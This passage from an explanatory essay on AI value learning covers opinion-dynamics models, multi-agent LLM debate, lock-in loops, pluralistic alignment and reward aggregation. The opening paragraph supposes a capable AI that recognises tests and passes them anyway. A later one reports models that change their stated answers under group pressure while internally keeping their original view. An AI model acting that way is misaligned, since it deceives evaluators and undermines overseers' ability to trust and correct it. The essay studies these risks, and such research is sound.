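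One reply is to make the change gradually and test throughout. The writer answers that a capable AI may recognise the tests and pass them anyway. Another reply is that better tools for inspecting models would still improve the odds. The writer agrees, but expects the benefit to level off quickly and considers this route almost certain to fail. That confidence seems excessive because it rests on imagining flaws that no test would catch, a method the writer admits could exaggerate the danger. However, the writer is persuasive on the weaker point that two AIs that pass all the same tests may still be in different basins.

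Finally, convergence needs a suitable target. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that the overseer's values may be distorted, for example by an ideology or a preference for advisers who always agree. A corrigible AI could preserve those distortions. The argument therefore needs a second basin, in which people and AI together move towards better values.

A commenter on the post suspects that such a basin exists if people are careful enough. Good habits of reasoning tend to expose mistakes, including those in the habits themselves. But the commenter expects the basin to be wide in some directions and very narrow in others. The post's writer doubts that humanity is putting nearly enough effort into the problem.

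Another commenter points out that people correct the AI but grow up in a society that the AI has helped to shape. The commenter argues that it would be astonishing if this process had only one possible outcome over several generations, even if people approved of every step. The S-shaped example shows how there could be several outcomes. The case for self-correction is therefore strongest when the AI is misinformed about wants that are fixed, and much weaker when the wants depend on the AI.

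### Learners that learn from one another

Value learners may also influence each other, since developers train models on other models' answers. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each learner repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including its own. If every learner influences every other, at least indirectly, and at least one gives some weight to its own opinion, they reach consensus.

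Suppose L gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and M's a weight of 0.2, while M gives its own 0.6 and L's 0.4. If L starts at 0.1 and M at 0.9, they move to 0.26 and 0.58 after one round and eventually agree on 0.37. L's starting opinion counts twice as much as M's in the result. If M had started at 0.6, they would have agreed on 0.27. The learners converge, but their shared opinion depends on where they started.

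Learners can fail to reach consensus if they ignore opinions too different from their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's bounded-confidence model, each learner averages only the opinions within distance $\varepsilon$ of its own. According to *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026), opinions in this model stop changing after finitely many rounds, and any remaining camps are more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

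For example, take five learners with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, they split after one round into a camp of three at 0.2 and a camp of two at 0.75. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.45, they all agree on 0.41 after three rounds. When opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ camps form, according to *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012). But raising $\varepsilon$ can sometimes create more camps. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions a case in which a slightly higher $\varepsilon$ turns a consensus into five camps.

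### Language models that debate moral cases

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested mutual influence by having GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit. The disputes were those that had most divided Reddit's commenters. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds.

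The pairs agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the disputes, and after debate only 9% to 17% remained unresolved. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini, though, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% of the 1,000 disputes, while Gemini changed its verdict in 41%. As in DeGroot's model, a learner that gives little weight to others' views has more influence on the consensus.

When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily conformed to earlier answers, and the speaking order strongly affected the verdicts. How readily a model conforms therefore depends partly on the format, and the same models can reach different conclusions about the same dispute if they answer in a different order.

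In some debates, the models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label the values behind each verdict. The overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that stayed unresolved. The models may have persuaded each other, or a model that changed its verdict may only have repeated the other's justification.

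Some evidence suggests that models can change their stated answers under group pressure without abandoning their earlier view. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studied four open models that changed their answers to factual questions when every other participant disagreed. The models' internal activity often still represented the fact behind the original answer. The same may not hold for moral questions, but treating a stated consensus as proof that the learners have converged would be risky.

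Debate can also strengthen a bias that the models share. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that when models with slight biases conform to one another, the group can become locked into a biased answer, especially if their replies have little randomness. Mixing different kinds of model reduced the effect. Differences between learners can therefore help while they are still looking for an answer.

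### Lock-in between people and AI

Feedback can lock in a belief across a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI and $N-1$ users who all estimate the same unknown quantity. Users make their own noisy observations and tell the AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and announces the result, which every user treats as independent evidence. But the announcement already contains the user's own belief, so the user counts the same evidence twice.

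Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone finds the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \le 1,$$

and that above this threshold the probability of finding it is zero. With 100 users, the threshold is as low as $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.1$. The left-hand side plays much the same role as $e$ in the rule $a + ex$. When it exceeds 1, old beliefs return stronger each time, and early errors outweigh everything people observe later. Two populations with different early errors would become certain of different falsehoods.

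The threshold may be less alarming than it looks. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust each opinion less as the group grows, and that fact-checking counteracts the loop. The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting, and it concerns a quantity that has a correct answer, while many disputes about values may not have one.

They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion from a Reddit debate and repeatedly consulted an "authority", the same model summarising everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of views. On one topic, the average opinion moved from close to the middle to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

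It is hard to tell whether people would behave like this, because the researchers instructed the copies to trust the authority and language models seem unusually inclined to agree. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), copies of a small Llama model usually reached similar positions in debates without being asked to seek consensus.

To get evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages in the WildChat dataset. Over the year the data covers, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

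Qiu and colleagues don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. Something else may have changed around the time of the updates, such as the tasks people brought to the chatbot. They suggest a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters the chatbot's answers for some users, to test whether the answers themselves narrow what people think and ask about.

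## What does divergence imply for AI that serves people who disagree?

A chatbot whose users disagree can fail them by treating them differently for reasons unrelated to them, such as a random seed, or by giving everyone the same answer when they want different ones. So a difference between two value learners may or may not be a fault, depending on its source. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to design AI that serves people with different values without imposing one set on all of them.

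### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism in AI models. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of views that the public considers acceptable, presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as some population does.

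*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton model sets out all three positions in one reply. If a steerable model is told to prioritize people with limited mobility, it reasons consistently from that priority. A distributional model gives one position per reply, choosing them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

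Convergence means something different for each form of pluralism. Two Overton models have converged if they cover the same positions, even if they word them differently. Two steerable models have converged if they respond alike to the same instruction. Two distributional models have converged if they give each answer with the same probability. Their replies will still often differ, so anyone who compared single replies could wrongly conclude that their values differ.

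Each form also has weaknesses. An Overton model can create false balance if its developer counts a baseless view as reasonable. Someone has to decide which perspectives a steerable model may adopt, and broad labels such as a nationality can lead to stereotypes. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and its developer has to choose whose opinions to match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that work on all three forms explains too little about how societies organise and contest values.

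### How well current models do

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Overton form with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions on subjects such as gun control. Each participant rated how well eight language models' replies to three of the questions represented their own view. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

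Each model covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on average. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the figure to 69%, so the models seem to leave out different views. Part of that rise is probably noise. Each question had about 60 participants, divided among roughly six viewpoints, so a few generous raters could lift one of eight replies over the threshold. On a score that gives common viewpoints more weight, the models averaged 0.48, less than the 0.52 they would have got by representing only the most common view on every question.

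The range of views a model presents also depends on the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. Two models could therefore present the same range of views in a test but different ranges to real users if one is more sycophantic.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well examples can steer a model. In many of the tasks, a model sees some of a person's answers and has to predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between base models and their developers' instruction-tuned versions, and raised it in only seven. One possible reason is that instruction tuning gives a model strong priors that examples can't easily override. If so, the model falls back on those priors when it should be adapting to its user.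 The paper's own method trains a base model on many sets of answers, each from one person or one population. On new tasks, the resulting models usually matched the base models' accuracy and occasionally beat it.

A model can respond to steering without coming any closer to the people it is supposed to represent. Suppose 60% of a community favours a proposal. A model favours it 50% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to answer as a member of that community. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the improvement as

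$$\Delta = D(P_0, P_H) - D(P_s, P_H),$$

where $P_H$ is the community's distribution of answers, $P_0$ the model's default distribution, $P_s$ its distribution after steering, and $D$ a measure of distance such as total variation. Here $\Delta$ is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$. The model moved in the right direction but went so far that it now represents the community worse.

Asking a model the same question in another language can change its answer in ways that don't reflect the values of that language's speakers. Farid and colleagues found that the moral values associated with models' judgments in a given language only sparsely and inconsistently matched those of people who speak it. Similar accuracy can also hide differences between models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which tests whether models apply an organisation's own policies, reports that in one domain models were similarly accurate but differed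 greatly in how closely their decision process followed the policy.

Jo (2026) studied the distributional form in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuning a small Llama model on the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions. Jo measured error by how much probability the model misplaced and how far along the answer scale it was misplaced. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average error fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards. But training also had unpredictable side effects. For example, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

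A model can closely match a whole population and still make serious errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

### A test for accidental divergence

To find out whether divergence tracks people or accidents of training, a developer could collect judgments from several communities, train models on each community's judgments from several base models, and repeat every combination with several seeds. Let $y_{cbs}$ be how often the model for community $c$, with base model $b$ and seed $s$, gives a blunt answer. Then

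$$y_{cbs} = \mu + C_c + B_b + (CB)_{cb} + S_{cbs},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $C$ the effect of the community, $B$ the effect of the base model and $S$ the effect of the seed. The term $CB$ captures any difference in how models from different bases respond to the same community. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, estimates how much of the variation comes from each source.

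As an invented example, suppose the variance is 0.04 between communities and 0.01 between seeds, and the base model has no effect. The standard deviations are then 20 and 10 percentage points, and communities account for 80% of the total variance. Two models for the same community would typically differ by about 14 points, and two models for different communities by about 32.

A developer who trained only one model per community would observe a variance of 0.05 and couldn't tell how much of it came from the seeds. With five seeds per community, the community averages would have a variance of $0.04 + 0.01/5 = 0.042$. The developer could calculate the seed variance of 0.01 from the spread among the five seeds, then subtract a fifth of it from 0.042 to recover the variance between communities, 0.04.

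If base models added a variance of 0.03 and the interaction between base and community added 0.02, the communities' share of the variance would fall from 80% to 40%. The interaction is easy to miss because models from different bases can have the same average behavior across communities. Suppose 80% of people in one community and 40% in another want blunt answers. Models trained from one base match those rates, while models trained from another give blunt answers 65% and 55% of the time. Both bases average 60%, but models from the second show only a quarter of the difference between the communities.

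A large share for communities shows only that models respond to their data, not that they serve the communities well. Suppose 60% of one community and 40% of another want blunt answers. If the first community's model gives blunt answers 90% of the time and the second's gives them 10% of the time, the community variance is large, but both communities are served badly. Liu and colleagues' models exaggerated party differences in this way. The developer therefore also has to compare each model with its community's measured views. On questions where the communities agree, the community variance should be close to zero. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model that produces false differences there amplifies stereotypes.

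All communities should also judge the same answers, or differences in style between the data sets will look like differences in values. Each community should supply at least two separate samples of raters, or chance differences between raters will look like differences between communities. Finally, the developer should report the results question by question. An average seed variance of 0.01 could mean a variance of zero on nine questions and 0.1 on the tenth, where the models would typically differ by about 45 points.

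Itzhak and colleagues' experiment on cognitive biases had nearly this design, but its data sets were general collections of instructions and didn't represent communities.

### When agreement is the fault

Learners can also converge on a result that serves people badly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people who disagree. The model's input doesn't include who made each judgment, so the model has to combine everyone's preferences into one score. They prove that if every pair of answers is equally common in the data, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

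In the paper's main example, an assistant helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. Those users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Mentioning them then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving them out. Learners with different priors would converge on leaving them out, and more data of the same kind would only make the learners more confident.

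A pooled reward can also favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. Return to the person who asks about leaving a secure job, and suppose there are four possible answers:

- A tells them to stay.
- B sets out the considerations clearly.
- C tells them to go.
- D is a rambling version of B.

Half of the raters are cautious and rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other half are bold and rank them C, B, D, A. The raters split evenly on every pair except B and D, where everyone prefers B. So B gets the highest score and D the lowest, with A and C tied in between.

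B may be a good compromise, or it may be only slightly better than useless to both groups. Comparisons can't distinguish these cases, because they don't record how much better one answer is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from pooled comparisons, however many there are. B also wins only because D is in the data. Without D, the other three answers tie, so two developers with the same raters could get different rankings because one of them included a bad answer. The cautious raters could also pretend to prefer D to B, which would turn B's win into a four-way tie and give A a chance of being chosen.

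Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can therefore use a low figure as a warning that the raters applied different standards.

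Raters often disagree, but much of their disagreement is about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two preference data sets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Standard reward models still favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

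In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' replies are. They gave models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the replies using numerical representations of their meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models' replies was also high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the replies compared it to a river.

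Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with scores for replies to unrelated requests, which are bound to be dissimilar. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains. Neither study collected replies from people, many of whom would presumably also compare time to a river. Replies about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and just changing the prompt made replies more varied.

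Uniform replies are a clear fault in a distributional model but not necessarily in an Overton model, since two models that both cover every reasonable view should give similar replies. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that apparent losses of diversity after alignment training came largely from removing poor answers and from combining several views in one longer reply. That is a reasonable defence of uniform replies when they contain the range of views, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't.

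### Would people agree if they reflected?

Pluralism would matter less if disagreements disappeared once people had thought long and carefully enough. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. The proposal doesn't need complete agreement, but it would give an AI little guidance if people still disagreed widely after reflection.

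There is some reason to expect convergence, because many moral disagreements rest on different beliefs about facts or on arguments that only one side has heard. The merging theorem supports this expectation for observable facts, but no similar theorem covers what people value once they agree on the facts.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a 2021 essay, *On the limits of idealized values*, that even one person's reflection may lead to different values, depending on what they learn, in what order, and which changes in their values count as improvements. Someone has to make these choices, and there may be no neutral way to do so. One reply is to use the person's present standards to choose the procedure, but those standards may be too vague to pick just one. Another is to trust only the conclusions that every reasonable procedure reaches, which is safer but could leave the most contested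 questions open.

For humanity to have a single target, each person would have to reach the same conclusions by any route of reflection, and those conclusions would have to be the same for everyone. In principle, researchers could apply the variance test here too, by having the same people reflect by several routes and comparing the variance between routes with the variance between people. Nobody can rerun a person's life, but studies of deliberation show how people's views change over a few minutes or hours.

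In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant and turned slogans such as "abortion is murder" into descriptions of what the person pays attention to when making a choice. Participants then read short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, forming what they call a moral graph.

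The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. If people's judgments had no common direction, the arrows would often form loops, but they formed only one small loop. About 4% of conflicts between values remained open. The final graph seemed fair to 89% of participants, even if others hadn't voted their own value the wisest.

The weak point is that GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers had told it to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases. A stricter test would show other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite move. If they approved of that move too, the agreement would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than any shared direction in people's values.

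The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, reads the opinion of each member of a group, drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse, and revises it in response to their criticisms. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants, people often moved towards a shared position after this process. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. Disagreement shrank in groups with the AI mediator but not in groups that talked without one.

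This effect may depend on hearing other people. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports that deliberative polls, in which groups of citizens discuss an issue, often reduce the spread of opinion. Conversations between individuals and AI models did not reduce it, perhaps because the models flattered their users.

But agreement within a group doesn't show that reflection has only one end point. Groups from the same population could each reach a stable conclusion and still end up far apart, as Polya urns do. To check, researchers could assign people to groups at random and measure how much the groups' conclusions differ. If they differ more than chance differences in membership can explain, the course of the discussion partly determines the result.

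### Ways to serve people who disagree

One response is to combine several models. Averaging the answer probabilities of ten models that differ only in seed would cut the seed variance from 0.01 to 0.001, leaving a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. But averaging can't remove a bias that all ten share. Jiang and colleagues warn that even models from different developers may add little variety if their training overlaps. The eight models in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study together covered more viewpoints than any single model, but still missed almost a third.

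Another response is to train a separate model for each community. In Modular Pluralism, a general language model draws on these community models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this system needs a further model to merge their outputs. The paper instead trains one small model to present several perspectives.

Community models make it clearer whose views an answer reflects, but someone has to define the communities. Wu and Bodhwani note that if all models have equal weight, splitting a community in two increases its influence. With three communities, each has a third of the weight, but if one splits, its two halves together have half. Small communities also supply less data, so chance affects their models more. If each model keeps retraining on its own users' conversations, communities that began with similar views could diverge,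 as the two learners with an S-shaped response did.

Developers could also choose an explicit rule for combining preferences instead of accepting the Borda count as the training method's default. Suppose answer A gives 70% of users a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing, while answer B gives everyone 6. A rule that maximises the average benefit would select A, which averages 7, while a rule that protects the worst-off group would select B. Applying either rule requires knowing how much people benefit, which comparisons don't measure. The developer would have to ask users for ratings or other evidence of how strong their preferences are, and users could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

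Perhaps the most promising arrangement is a shared core with local variation. All models would follow the same rules on some matters, such as refusing to help with violence, and adapt to their communities on the rest. If this worked, the variance test would show variance between communities that is close to zero on core questions and matches the real differences between people on the others. Variance between seeds would be close to zero on both.

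It is hard to agree on a core that is specific enough to be useful. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that such methods favour vague principles, and cite "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" as an example. People will also disagree about which questions belong in the core. For example, many people on both sides of the abortion debate would say that abortion belongs there.

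### Should a random seed decide contested questions?

Even a small seed effect raises a fairness problem. Suppose one seed produces a chatbot that encourages people to leave secure jobs, and another produces one that advises them to stay. The developer releases one of the two, and millions of people receive its advice. Nobody had a reason to choose that advice over the opposite, so nobody can justify it to the people it harms.

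One reply is that chance can be a fair way to choose between equally reasonable options, which is why many countries select juries by lot. But a lottery is normally open, and everyone knows the possible outcomes. A seed is also a single draw that applies to every user of the model, whereas a chatbot that chose at random in each conversation would give each view its share of users. If half of all seeds produced a chatbot that always encouraged people and half produced one that always discouraged them, the process would be balanced on average, but each release would be one-sided.

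In most of the experiments described earlier, the seed changed how strong a tendency was without reversing it. That is reassuring for questions on which the data clearly favour one side, but on contested questions the two sides are nearly balanced, so a small change can reverse the answer. If the average model gives one side a 51% probability and the standard deviation across seeds is 3 points, more than a third of seeds will favour the other side. This matters a great deal if the chatbot always gives the more probable answer, but little if it gives each answer in proportion to its probability.

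The best argument for tolerating accidental differences between chatbots is that if they all gave identical advice, an error in it would reach everybody. But varying the seed gives little protection, since models that differ only in seed tend to share the biases of their data, as D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models did. A developer who wants variety could deliberately build models that represent known points of view and tell users which one they are talking to.

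The objection therefore seems right about seed effects that nobody has looked for, and much weaker when developers use chance openly. Developers can't avoid using random seeds, but they can train several models with different seeds and compare their answers to contested questions before release. If the models disagree on a question that also divided the raters, the chatbot could present the main views or ask what matters most to the user. If the raters agreed, the models' disagreement is a training fault for the developer to fix.
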